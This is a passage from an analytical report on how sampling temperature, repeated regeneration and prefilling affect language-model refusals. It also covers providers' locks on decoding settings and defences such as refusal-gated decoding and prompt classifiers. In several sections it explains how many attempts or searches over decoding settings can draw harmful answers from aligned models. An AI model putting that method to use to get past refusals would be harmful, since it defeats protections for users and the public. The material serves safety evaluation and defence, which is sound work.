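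Average harmfulness does rise with temperature in some models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared fine-tuned models at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Average harmfulness was always higher at 0.7 in the models based on Llama, but temperature had no discernible effect in those based on Mistral. Many hobbyist roleplay models are fine-tuned versions of open-weight models, so a creative product may well run on a model closer to these than to the original releases.

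Flip rates also include noise unrelated to temperature. Under greedy decoding, Llama gave five identical responses to only 73.4% of Larsen's prompts and Qwen 2.5 to 17.6%, probably because of small differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic. The judge also gave mixed labels for nine of the 154 prompts where Qwen 2.5's five greedy responses were identical. The rise in flip rate from T = 0 to T = 1 is therefore better evidence about temperature than the flip rate at either setting.

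The measured instability also depends on how partial answers are labeled. When Larsen pooled all 20 responses per prompt across the four temperatures, 24.9% of prompts had a flip. Counting partial answers as refusals lowered this to 11.4%, and counting them as compliance lowered it to 17.8%. Much of the instability therefore comes from differences in how fully a model declines, or in how the judge reads a hedged answer.

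The effect also depends on the subject of the prompt. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. Of the 112 prompts about copyright, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Models seem to respond less consistently when it's unclear whether a request is harmful. In a writing app, refusals may be least predictable for requests to reproduce song lyrics or passages from novels, where complying could cause legal trouble but not physical harm.

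### One answer or many attempts

If a single response has a probability p of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe response in N attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

provided the attempts are independent and p stays the same. A higher temperature changes p, while pressing "regenerate" changes N. When p is small, P is roughly N × p, so ten attempts are about as dangerous as one attempt at a setting that makes failure ten times as likely.

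Howard and colleagues found that, on average, a single sample at T = 2 lost 8.1% of the refusals given under greedy decoding, while ten samples at T = 1 produced at least one coherent non-refusal for 11.4% of the refused prompts. Ten attempts at the default temperature were therefore riskier than one attempt at double that temperature. An app that shows users several drafts for variety takes on some of this risk even if it doesn't raise the temperature.

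Sampling more responses per prompt reveals more prompts that can produce an unsafe response, even when the average share of unsafe responses doesn't change. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 safety-test prompts, first with five responses each and then with 150. The share of unsafe responses was 7.50% with five responses and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response about doubled, from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the share stayed at 0.63% while the number of such prompts rose from 84 to 290.

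These results also show that failures were concentrated in a minority of prompts. Across 150 attempts, 73% of the prompts never failed, whereas practically all would have failed at least once if each had carried Qwen's average risk of 7.5%. Asking again therefore does little for a user whose request is in that majority, but a borderline request may need only a few attempts.

With enough attempts, rare failures appear for a large share of requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compared one greedy response with 10,000 samples at T = 1 for each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, but at least one of the 10,000 samples was harmful for 74.0% of them. The figures were 1.0% and 27.1% for Microsoft's Phi-4, and 0.3% and 17.9% for Olmo 3 7B.

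Judges' mistakes add up over so many samples. If a judge wrongly labelled one safe response in 10,000 as harmful, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests. The low figure for Olmo 3 suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's responses, but some of the 74% for Llama could still be judging errors. Hardly anyone will regenerate a response 10,000 times, either.

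A company with many users should care most about the average failure rate, because the expected number of harmful responses is that rate times the number of dangerous requests. Someone trying to stop a determined user should care about repeated attempts, since that user needs only one success. Repeated attempts are also a risk in automated data generation, because a pipeline can submit the same question many times and discard the refusals.

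Users who can change the decoding settings as well as repeat the request have even more options. As Angell and colleagues note, Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that searching through decoding settings alone could get aligned open-weight models to answer harmful requests.

The studies seem to disagree mostly because they measure different things. Howard and colleagues count refusals lost relative to greedy decoding and go up to T = 2, where the losses are largest. Larsen and Prasad and Pal stop at T = 1 and count changes in either direction. The table compares the averages.

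| What the study counts | Responses per prompt | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy refusals lost (Howard and colleagues) | 1 | 0% by definition | 3.2% | 8.1% |
| Refused prompts with a coherent non-refusal (Howard and colleagues) | 10 | 0% by definition | 11.4% | 23.2% |
| Harmful prompts with a decision flip (Larsen) | 5 | 7.8% | 19.4% | not tested |

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.1 appears to change average harm only slightly and to make refusals somewhat less predictable. At 2, a deployer should expect a real loss of refusals, even after allowing for gibberish and harmless prompts. The flip rate and the average need to be read together, since a reader who saw only the flip rate could conclude that a temperature of 1 ruins a fifth of a model's refusals, while the average alone could make temperature seem irrelevant.

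### From test prompts to writing apps

The largest model Larsen tested has 12 billion parameters, and the largest that Howard and colleagues tested has 27 billion. The leading commercial models probably have far more. Within the tested range, larger models did not clearly keep more of their refusals. The largest Gemma model kept the most in its family, but the smallest kept more than the middle one, and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen lost more at T = 2 than either of the smaller Qwens. A frontier model could be much more stable, or it could fail on different prompts, and these results don't show which.

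Howard and colleagues also switched off reasoning in the models that offer it. A model that reasons before answering has many more tokens in which to recognise a dangerous request, which might make its refusals steadier. But a high temperature would also disturb the reasoning, so the net effect could be stronger or weaker refusals.

The test conversations were much shorter than those in a roleplay app. Larsen and Howard et al. both gave each model a single request, and Howard et al. stopped each response after 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph. A roleplay model may have hundreds of earlier messages in its context, along with instructions to stay in character. Its most likely next words would then continue the scene, and "I'm sorry" could be an improbable way to start. If refusal is already the less likely option, a higher temperature could make it a little more common, but the model would still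 refuse too rarely.

Fiction is also harder to judge. Three of the researchers labelled 50 responses by hand to check Howard and colleagues' judge models, and their majority label matched the judges' on 45. On the other five, the judges labelled the response a refusal and most of the researchers didn't, so the judges may slightly overstate how many refusals remain. Two of the five concerned fictional things, Sherlock Holmes's medical records and the coordinates of Wonderland. If the judges are unreliable on these, they would probably be less reliable still on a villain's monologue about poison.

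The wording of a request may matter more than the temperature. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to get around the safety training. The probability of a harmful response sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude between versions with the same meaning. No temperature change in these studies had an average effect near that size. A writing app routinely adds its own instructions, a character description and the story so far to each request, and any of these could change the chance of a refusal more than raising the temperature from 1 to 1.3.

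## Which decoding settings do commercial providers allow?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have largely stopped letting customers raise the temperature of their newest models. Anthropic's service rejects a custom value, Google's ignores it, and OpenAI's accepts one only when the model answers without reasoning first. Google has linked its advice on temperature to the quality of the model's reasoning, while Anthropic and OpenAI document their rules without explaining them. Users can still adjust the temperature of open-weight models, and at least one unhappy Gemini user has announced they are switching to one.

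### How the controls disappeared

Providers used to offer randomness as a feature. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot let users choose a creative, balanced or precise style. Google's first Gemini model for developers accepted temperatures from 0 to 1, and Google raised the maximum to 2 for later models, including Gemini 1.5. Google Cloud's *Experiment with parameter values* explained that the wider range let customers "meaningfully increase randomness", and suggested raising the temperature if answers were too generic.

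OpenAI was the first of the three providers to remove sampling settings, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a participant listed the company's models and noted that the reasoning models generally allow no sampling settings. The oldest reasoning model on the list is o1, from December 2024. Anthropic and Google followed in 2026.

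| Provider | Model | Date | What happens to a custom temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 | December 2024 | Not supported |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Works only with reasoning off |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | By November 2026 | Not supported, because reasoning is always on |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna | By November 2026 | Works only with reasoning off |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 | 2024 | Works from 0 to 2 |
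| Google | Gemini 3 | November 2025 | Works, but Google strongly recommends 1 |
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Has no effect |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | November 2026 | Has no effect |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Causes an error |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Causes an error |

OpenAI ties temperature to a setting called reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless the effort is "none", a level that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have. The guide doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, but the same rule would prevent developers from setting a custom temperature if that model's reasoning can't be turned off either.

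The cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra does have a "none" level, and OpenAI recommends that model for "clear, natural writing". A company building a fiction app can therefore still set the temperature on the model OpenAI suggests for prose, but only with reasoning switched off. Howard and colleagues also switched reasoning off when they measured the drop in refusals by their open-weight models, so OpenAI permits high temperatures in roughly the condition they tested.

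Anthropic tightened its rules in steps. According to lbesenyei's bug report, *Claude newer models throw error when using temperature and top_p*, models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned an error if a request set both temperature and top-p. From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, Anthropic returns an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. Recent versions of its Python library don't define the three settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit them for those models too, and describes an effort setting that controls how deeply the model thinks.

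The lock also applies when another company hosts Claude. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page for Amazon's cloud customers, temperature must be 1.0 or unset and top-p must be 0.99 or unset, so customers can only exclude the least likely tokens, up to 1% of the total probability. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* gives nearly the same limits for a model launched in June 2026.

Google restricted these settings more gradually. It recommended a temperature of 1 for Gemini 3 but still accepted other values. When Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash, participants in *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*, a thread on its developer forum, complained that they could no longer adjust the settings, although one reported that the API still accepted them. The API began ignoring custom values with Gemini 3.6 Flash, released on 21 July 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists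 the defaults as temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 and top-k 64.

Google announced in the same release that the change would apply to all future Gemini models and that later generations would return an error. The first Gemini 4 models didn't yet do so, at least for apps that use Google's Firebase platform. Firerun's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Reaches Firebase AI Logic and Rejects Old Settings* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Hydrogen still ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. For Gemini 4 Carbon, which became generally available two days before Hydrogen, Real Python's *Gemini 4 Carbon Explained* tells developers to tune the model through its thinking level, Google's version of reasoning effort.

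Google also removed the frequency penalty and the presence penalty, which deal with repetition more directly than temperature does, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen returns an error for either. A frequency penalty lowers a token's score for each time the text has already used it, while a presence penalty lowers the score only once, after the first use. Both would appeal to a roleplay company whose characters keep repeating a phrase.

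A provider that ignores a setting can mislead customers more than one that rejects it. An app with a creativity slider that controls only the temperature would keep working after a switch to Gemini 3.6 Flash, but the slider would do nothing. The same can happen when customers use Claude through an intermediary. OpenRouter silently drops the temperature from requests to Claude Opus 4.7, whereas Anthropic's own API would return an error. A developer who set the temperature to 1.3 might then credit that setting for prose the model wrote at 1.

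### The reasons providers give

Of the three providers, only Google explains why customers should keep the default temperature. Its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* says that the model's reasoning is "optimized for the default setting" and that temperatures below 1 may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning.

That warning is about low temperatures, and Google doesn't mention any danger from high ones, either to reasoning or to refusals. Google gave this explanation when it was still only recommending a temperature of 1. Reasoning quality is a plausible reason for later disabling the setting too, but Google didn't give a reason in its July 2026 notice.

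Google's suggested replacements are also aimed at customers who want less randomness. In the July notice, Google recommends writing explicit rules into the system instruction "to improve determinism". For the next model, Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* suggests controlling determinism through the thinking level and a fixed response format. Neither page offers a replacement for customers who raised the temperature to get fresher prose.

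Anthropic recommends guiding its models' behaviour through prompting. It adds that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs, which is a fair warning to developers who relied on it for that. But the warning doesn't explain why customers can't set the temperature to 0.7 or 1.2.

A conflict with reasoning wouldn't fully explain Anthropic's rule either, because Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject a custom temperature even when reasoning is off. Opus 4.7 answers without reasoning unless a request turns it on, and Opus 5 lets customers turn it off at most effort levels. OpenAI, by contrast, restores the temperature control on some models when reasoning is off. Anthropic may have wanted one simple rule for every request, or it may have had another reason that it hasn't published.

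OpenAI lists temperature and top-p among the unsupported parameters without comment. It acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra may reuse phrases across sessions, and advises developers to specify the style they need in the prompt. Writers raise the temperature to address a similar complaint.

None of the three companies cites safety as a reason for restricting temperature, so the restrictions aren't evidence that the companies found high temperatures dangerous. The restrictions may still affect safety.

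Anthropic and Google also stopped accepting prefilled replies, in which the customer writes the opening of an answer and the model continues it. Anthropic removed prefilling with Claude Opus 4.6, one version before it locked the temperature, and Google removed both prefilling and temperature control with Gemini 3.6 Flash. Prefilling is probably a greater threat to refusals than temperature, because a customer who writes the opening of a reply doesn't have to sample repeatedly until the model happens to comply. In their migration guides, the companies again recommend replacements, such as instructions and structured outputs, without mentioning safety.

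### What a lock at 1 does to refusals

A customer who can't raise the temperature above 1 usually can't lower it either, which causes problems for some safety tools. In *BadRequestError as gpt-5 only supports temperature=1*, kevin-yauris reported a failed attempt to use GPT-5 mini with NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to language models. The toolkit requested a temperature of 0.001, presumably to make the checks consistent, and OpenAI's API rejected the request because the model supported only the default of 1.

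In Howard and colleagues' tests, locking the temperature at 1 would have preserved about five of every 100 refusals seen under greedy decoding for a deployer who wanted a temperature of 2, and lost about three for one who wanted greedy decoding. Few products seem to run near 2, while common advice for precise tasks is to stay at 0.3 or lower. The lock may therefore keep more customers from a steadier setting than from a riskier one.

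Customers who preferred a low temperature mostly lose consistency, since Larsen's models switched between refusing and complying more often at T = 1 but fully complied least often there. A support chatbot required to run at 1 might give different customers different answers to the same borderline request without becoming more harmful on average. Providers may also have trained and tested the locked models at 1.

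Truncation can make a fixed temperature of 1 safer than it sounds. In the earlier example of a refusal with a 98% probability, Google's fixed top-p of 0.95 would discard the helpful opening, so the model would refuse every time. In the three-word ghost story, the same settings would keep "man", "child" and "fox", because the first two together have only 91% of the probability, which is below the 95% cutoff. The model's output would stay varied except where it is nearly certain, which is roughly what a creative product with reliable refusals needs. Real refusals are less clear-cut, and a borderline request with a 70% chance of refusal would still get a mix of refusals and helpful answers.

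Locking the temperature also does not prevent repeated attempts, and ten attempts at T = 1 were riskier than one at T = 2. Some APIs no longer return several candidates from one request, but a customer can still send the same request ten times.

### What developers object to

The most detailed objection is *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, a post by an anonymous developer on Google's forum. The developer argues that Google removed standard engineering tools without enough warning or an adequate replacement, and that customers will leave for services that still offer them.

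According to the post, the interactive fiction tools SillyTavern, Agnai and RisuAI have tens of thousands of active users between them. The post describes Gemini as that community's preferred model because of its knowledge, handling of long contexts and literary quality. It says these users need a variable temperature to control how inventive the story is, and a form of prefilling so that the model can continue from an exact point in the text. It also says game developers need to tune characters to seem natural without becoming erratic.

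But the author mostly asks for low temperatures. The post lists six commercial uses, and three of them need little or no randomness:

- **Customer support:** 0.1 to 0.3
- **Code generation:** 0 to 0.2
- **Data extraction:** 0
- **Marketing copy:** 0.8 to 1.2
- **Testing different versions of a text:** 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0
- **Games:** adjustable, with no figure given

Only the range for marketing copy goes above a temperature of 1, and it stops at 1.2. In the invented refusal example, going from 1 to 1.2 would reduce the probability of a refusal from 98% to about 96%. If the list is typical, the lock frustrates many customers while preventing a rather small increase in risk, and preventing that increase may not have been one of its purposes.

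Long conversations can also need less randomness. In the thread about Gemini 3.5 Flash, one user argued that longer contexts need a lower temperature and top-p, and that the model is unsuitable for long chats without them.

The author assumes that Google acted partly for safety and proposes three tiers of access in response. Free users could choose temperatures from 0 to 1 and couldn't prefill replies. Verified, paying developers would get the full range, with monitoring of what they prefill, and companies with contracts could also customise their safety settings. The free tier is the most relevant to refusals, because a ceiling of 1 would block risky high settings while leaving the steadier low ones available. But it wouldn't address Google's stated concern that Gemini reasons worse at temperatures below 1.

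Some of the post's evidence is wrong. A comparison table shows Gemini as the only major service without these controls and lists Claude Opus 4.8 as having full control, but Anthropic had rejected custom values since Opus 4.7. The author later said the data came from Gemini and apologised for any errors. The complaint about the lack of warning is only partly fair. Google had recommended a temperature of 1 since Gemini 3 and ignored custom values before it began rejecting them, though advising users to avoid a setting does not warn them that it will stop working.

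Other participants agreed with the post. One wrote that writers, game makers and hobby programmers all had reasons to want the controls, and that better prompts could not replace these settings. This user was already moving projects to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, because it offered both temperature and top-p. Another said they used to start testing any new model by removing nearly all randomness to see how it followed instructions, but could no longer do so.

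These views come from people annoyed enough to post, so we can't infer from them how many customers object. But some developers who want control over randomness evidently see open-weight models as the obvious alternative.

### What open-weight models allow

The provider of an open-weight model can only recommend a temperature, and the recommendations differ a good deal. The values for Llama and DeepSeek were given earlier. The values for the Kimi models are those that their Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, uses on its own service.

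| Model | Temperature | Top-p |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Fixed by Moonshot | 0.95, fixed by Moonshot |

None of these values is specific to fiction. Ant Ling gives separate advice for creative tasks, but it recommends a larger top-k rather than a higher temperature. A deployer who accepts the recommended values will therefore sample from the model's own distribution or a narrower one.

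Differences between defaults still matter. In the invented refusal example, the helpful opening would have a probability of about 0.15% at a temperature of 0.6 and 2% at 1.0. A roleplay company could make a change of that size by replacing one Kimi model with another and accepting the new default, if the two models were otherwise equally likely to refuse. They may well not be, and the new model's safety training could easily have a larger effect than the change in temperature.

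Some Chinese providers also restrict decoding settings, so the forum user who praised Chinese models for keeping the controls was only partly right. Moonshot doesn't let customers change the temperature, the top-p or the number of responses per request for Kimi K2.6, and DeepSeek's service ignores the temperature when its models reason. These restrictions are similar to the American ones but easier to avoid. Kimi K2.6's weights are public, so a customer can download the model or use another host, whereas Anthropic can enforce its rule wherever Claude runs.

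Other hosts are usually more permissive. OpenRouter accepts temperatures up to 2 and describes higher values as encouraging "more diverse and less common responses", although the host that receives the request may ignore the setting. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can choose any settings they like.

### Where the demand for variety goes

When a provider locks its decoding settings, customers lose one way to get variety but still want it. A company that built its product around a temperature slider can move to an open-weight model, stay on an older closed model that still accepts the setting, use one of OpenAI's smaller models with reasoning off, or keep its current provider and rely on prompts.

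The safety effect of a lock depends on which of these options customers choose. Suppose a group of similar writing apps would run a closed model at T = 1.5 if they could. Judging by the averages from Howard and colleagues, locking the temperature at 1 would preserve about 1.7 more refusals for every 100 requests that greedy decoding would refuse. Now suppose some of the apps move to an open-weight model that refuses 20 fewer of those requests, a figure invented for illustration. The lock would reduce refusals overall once more than about 8% of the apps had moved. If the open-weight model refused just as reliably, the move itself would not reduce refusals, but an app that moves may also lose the provider's filters, and it can still raise the temperature.

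There is little evidence of how many users have moved. The GLM user is one person, and the long post predicts migration without measuring any. Roleplay on OpenRouter shifted heavily towards open-weight models during 2025, before Anthropic and Google locked their settings, so the locks can't have caused that shift. If it continued in 2026, permissive content rules and low prices could explain it as well as the locks could.

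OpenRouter's records could provide a better test. If the lock drove roleplayers away, the share of roleplay tokens going to Gemini should have fallen faster after 21 July 2026 than before, and apps that had sent custom temperatures should have left in greater numbers than apps that hadn't. A comparison with programming traffic would help separate the effect of the lock from the effects of changes in price or quality. OpenRouter doesn't appear to have published such an analysis.

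A company can keep its slider by postponing an upgrade, because the removals did not affect Claude models before Opus 4.7 or Gemini models before 3.6 Flash. It then misses any improvements in the newer model's safety training, and it will have to choose again when the provider retires the older model.

Customers who stay on the locked models have to get their variety from the prompt. The temperature stays at 1, but refusals may still change, since wording can affect them more than temperature does. A company that instructs a character never to break the mood of a scene takes a greater risk than one that writes livelier instructions for its ghost stories, because a refusal would break the mood and so violate the instruction.

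Locked settings also make providers more responsible for how similar their models' answers are. When customers could adjust the temperature, a provider could answer complaints about stale prose by pointing to the setting, as Google once did. At a fixed temperature of 1, the variety of answers to a given prompt depends almost entirely on the model's training, which only the provider can change if the model is closed. A provider that trained its model to write more varied story openings would have to do so without also making its answers to questions about weapons more varied.

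## Can a product offer variety without weakening refusals?

A product can offer variety and keep its refusals. The easiest way is to leave the temperature unchanged and ask the model for several answers at once, which in tests made its writing up to about twice as varied and lowered its refusal rate by less than one percentage point. If a deployer still wants a high temperature, the software can check whether the model would refuse before sampling an answer, which preserves most of the refusals that would otherwise be lost at T = 2. Two other approaches add variety by mixing in words from a base model or by retraining the model, but their published tests don't cover refusals.

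### Checking for a refusal before sampling

Refusals tend to open with the same few words, so a few greedy tokens are usually enough to tell whether one is coming. Howard and colleagues built refusal-gated decoding on this regularity. When a prompt arrives, the software does the following:

1. It starts a greedy response, one token at a time.
2. After each of the first few tokens, it compares the text so far with a list of known refusal openings.
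3. If the text can no longer be the start of a refusal on the list, the software throws it away and samples a new answer from the original prompt at the high temperature.
4. If the text does match an opening on the list, greedy decoding continues to the end, and the user gets that refusal.

For a ghost story, the greedy response might begin with "The", which starts no refusal on the list, so the check ends after one token. If it begins with "I", the software needs at least one more token, because the response could continue as "I cannot" or "I remember the house". The software keeps the results of the model's first pass over the prompt, so the model doesn't have to process the prompt again for the new sample. The story comes from the same distribution as it would without the check, because the greedy tokens are discarded before sampling.

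The list combines common refusal phrases with openings learned for each model. To find the learned openings, the researchers gave each model 1,000 practice prompts, half of them harmful, and collected one greedy response and ten samples at T = 1 per prompt. A judge model labelled the refusals. The researchers kept a new opening only if at least 98% of the practice responses that began with it were refusals, which added between 2 and 20 openings per model.

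At T = 2, the method preserved an average of 98.3% of greedy refusals across the seven models, compared with 91.9% for ordinary sampling. Writing out a full greedy response before deciding preserved no more refusals and nearly doubled the waiting time. The short check added 2.2% to 4.3% to the median time for requests that the model didn't refuse. These responses were at most 128 tokens long, and the check used one to three extra tokens on average, so the relative delay for a whole chapter should be smaller.

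The method helps even more against repeated attempts, because a prompt that triggers the check gets the same greedy refusal however often the user presses "regenerate". At T = 2, the check cut the average share of refused prompts that produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten attempts from 23.2% to about 5%. A service with the check at T = 2 would therefore resist repeated attempts better than one without it at the usual setting of T = 1, where the share was 11.4%.

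A faster version first uses the classifier that predicts a refusal from the model's internal state. If the prediction is confident, as it often is, the software acts on it and skips the greedy tokens. Otherwise, it runs the usual check. This version preserved about as many refusals and added at most 0.5% to the median time. For six of the seven models, the researchers had computed the internal readings in advance, so those timings leave out some of the work. On Llama, where the classifier ran live, the added time was 0.2%.

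### Which refusals the check misses

The check misses refusals that open in unexpected ways. Of the greedy refusals it missed, 37% began by deflecting, for example by stating the assistant's purpose, and 26% began by objecting that the request was illegal or rested on a false premise. Another 25% were plain refusals in words that weren't on the list, such as "No, I cannot". The prompts that drew these missed refusals went to ordinary sampling, where most still ended in a refusal. The check missed about a fifth of Qwen2.5's refusals, the most of any model, but only 4.3% of them were lost.

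Few of the missed refusals began by agreeing to help, and only 31 of the study's 8,512 greedy refusals did so before declining. That proportion could be much higher in models that, like GPT-5, learn to give a safe partial answer instead of a flat refusal. A partial answer may open exactly like a full one, leaving the software no distinctive phrase to look for. A roleplay model that declines in character would cause the same problem, so a deployer would need to build its phrase list from its own product's conversations.

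A more basic limit is that the method protects only the refusals a model would already make. If greedy decoding answers a dangerous question, the software finds no refusal in the opening and samples an answer at the high temperature. On the prompts that the models should have refused, the check raised the refusal rate at T = 2 from 79.7% to 84.1%, about the same rate as with greedy decoding, so the models still failed to refuse about one in six.

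The method also preserves mistaken refusals. On the 1,350 prompts that the models should have answered, the average answer rate at T = 2 fell from 89.3% to 87.7%. This drop is small on average but annoying for the people affected. Under ordinary sampling, a crime writer whose harmless request is refused can sometimes get an answer by trying again, but with the check they get the same refusal each time.

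Other decoding methods are designed to make the model refuse more often. SafeDecoding shifts the first two tokens of a response towards the choices of a safety-tuned version of the model. Howard and colleagues tried it on Llama 3.1 8B at T = 2. In the largest test set, it refused 93.4% of the harmful prompts, compared with 75.7% for refusal-gated decoding, but answered only 70.9% of the harmless ones, compared with 91.9%. In a smaller set, it answered only 33.9% of the harmless prompts. A fiction product could hardly use a model that refused so many harmless requests.

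### Classifiers that read the prompt

A product can also use a separate classifier to decide which prompts are safe to sample at a high temperature. Howard and colleagues tested three classifiers. Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral are language models trained to recognise unsafe text, and the Truncated Polynomial Classifier (TPC) reads the internal state of the model that will write the answer. When a classifier flagged a prompt, the software used greedy decoding to answer it, and sampled answers to the other prompts as usual.

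The table shows the results at a high temperature (T = 2). The third column covers prompts from the JailbreakBench test set that the models answered under greedy decoding. It gives the share of these prompts that the models still answered with each method, with the range across the seven models.

| Check before sampling | Greedy refusals preserved | Answered prompts left at high temperature | Added median time |
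|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 100% | none |
| Llama Guard 4 | 95.3% | 86–94% | 4.5–18.7% |
| Shieldstral | 97.5% | 47–60% | 1.1–3.1% |
| TPC | 97.3% | 23–39% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Refusal-gated decoding | 98.3% | 99–100% | 2.2–4.3% |

Shieldstral and TPC preserved nearly as many refusals as refusal-gated decoding, but they sent many more answerable prompts to greedy decoding. JailbreakBench pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject, which makes it a hard test for a classifier. Qwen2.5 answered 96 of its prompts under greedy decoding, and only nine of those were harmful. Shieldstral sent 49 of the 96 to greedy decoding, so at least 40 of the 49 were harmless. Someone writing a thriller about a poisoner would probably have prompts sent to greedy decoding often, and would then get the same scene on every attempt.

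The diversions look more reasonable on the largest test set, where Qwen2.5 answered 1,184 prompts, 244 of them harmful, and Shieldstral diverted about 210. The model may well have been wrong to answer many of the diverted prompts. The study counts every diversion as an error because the goal was to reproduce the model's own decisions, including the bad ones. A deployer who mainly wants less harm might prefer the classifier's decisions.

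Diverting a prompt to greedy decoding doesn't block it, however, so the user still gets a dangerous answer if the model complies under greedy decoding. The deployer could have the classifier reject flagged prompts outright, which would stop some of these answers but also turn away many of the harmless requests it flags by mistake.

### Why an output filter still matters

An output filter can stop a dangerous answer whether the temperature weakened a refusal or the model would have complied anyway. Howard and colleagues write that decisions about which requests to refuse belong to training or to a separate moderation layer, which a deployer can run alongside their method.

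Suppose a service receives 1,000 dangerous requests at T = 2, its model refuses at the average rates above, and every response that isn't a refusal is harmful. Ordinary sampling would produce 203 harmful answers, and refusal-gated decoding 159. An output filter that caught 90% of harmful answers (an invented figure) would reduce these numbers to about 20 and 16. The filter would prevent far more harmful answers than refusal-gated decoding, because most of them come from prompts that the model never refuses reliably.

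The benefit would depend on how well the filter handles the product's text. A filter that flags every fictional murder as a threat is useless to a novelist, and one that skips anything in quotation marks would miss working instructions in a villain's speech. The check on the model's own refusals is still a useful backup for such gaps, particularly since it takes so few resources.

### Asking for several answers at once

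Customers who want variety may not need a higher temperature. Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, which changes the prompt instead. An app replaces "Tell me a joke about coffee" with a request for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. The app can then show all five or pick one at random.

Zhang and colleagues expect this to help because typicality bias leads an aligned model to give the most typical response to a prompt. When the prompt asks for one joke, that response is the most typical joke. When it asks for a range of jokes with probabilities, that response is a varied set, which resembles the range the model learned before alignment training.

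Zhang and colleagues tested Verbalized Sampling on poems, stories and jokes, with 30 responses to each of 100 prompts per task. They report that it increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for one answer at a time. For stories by GPT-4.1, the average semantic distance between responses to the same prompt rose from 0.19 to 0.29. When the prompt was to begin a story with "Without a goodbye", ordinary prompting kept producing stories about a woman called Elara who had left her partner. Verbalized Sampling produced stories about a friend's email, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapsed during a set.

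The effect on quality varied between models. With the basic version of Verbalized Sampling, an AI judge's score for GPT-4.1's stories fell from 59.7 to 54.5 out of 100, while the score for Gemini 2.5 Pro's stories hardly changed. Asking for further batches of answers over several turns kept GPT-4.1's score at 58.9 and produced slightly more variety than the basic version. The basic version gave a better balance of variety and quality than direct prompting at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4. An app can combine it with a higher temperature if the provider allows one.

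The probabilities may matter less than the list. The table shows human raters' average scores for pairs of responses, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

A plain list gave nearly all of the benefit for jokes but almost none for stories, where the probabilities seem to have made the difference. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), a paper on choosing the most varied model for each prompt, tested questions with many short answers. It reports that when GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, the paper's own prompt, which asks for all the answers, covered 92.8% of the valid ones, compared with 77.6% for the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model,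 the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. A brainstorming tool that needs many names could therefore just ask for a long list.

### Whether Verbalized Sampling weakens refusals

Zhang and colleagues also tested six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, on 353 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, a publicly available safety benchmark. The table shows the average refusal rates.

| Prompting method | Harmful prompts refused |
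|---|---|
| One answer | 98.22% |
| One answer after step-by-step reasoning | 98.58% |
| Plain list | 97.20% |
| One answer per turn over several turns | 98.60% |
| Verbalized Sampling, basic | 97.45% |
| Verbalized Sampling with step-by-step reasoning | 97.81% |
| Verbalized Sampling over several turns | 97.91% |

The basic version lost 0.77 percentage points, or about three refusals per model. The rates for a single method typically differed by about one point between models, so this loss could easily be noise. If it is real, the share of prompts that didn't get a refusal rose from 1.8% to 2.6%, a large relative increase from a small base. The plain list did slightly worse, which suggests that any loss comes from asking for several answers and not from the probabilities. A reply with five answers plausibly gives a model more chances to include a dangerous one. The measured rate also depends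 on how the judge treats a reply that contains four refusals and one dangerous answer.

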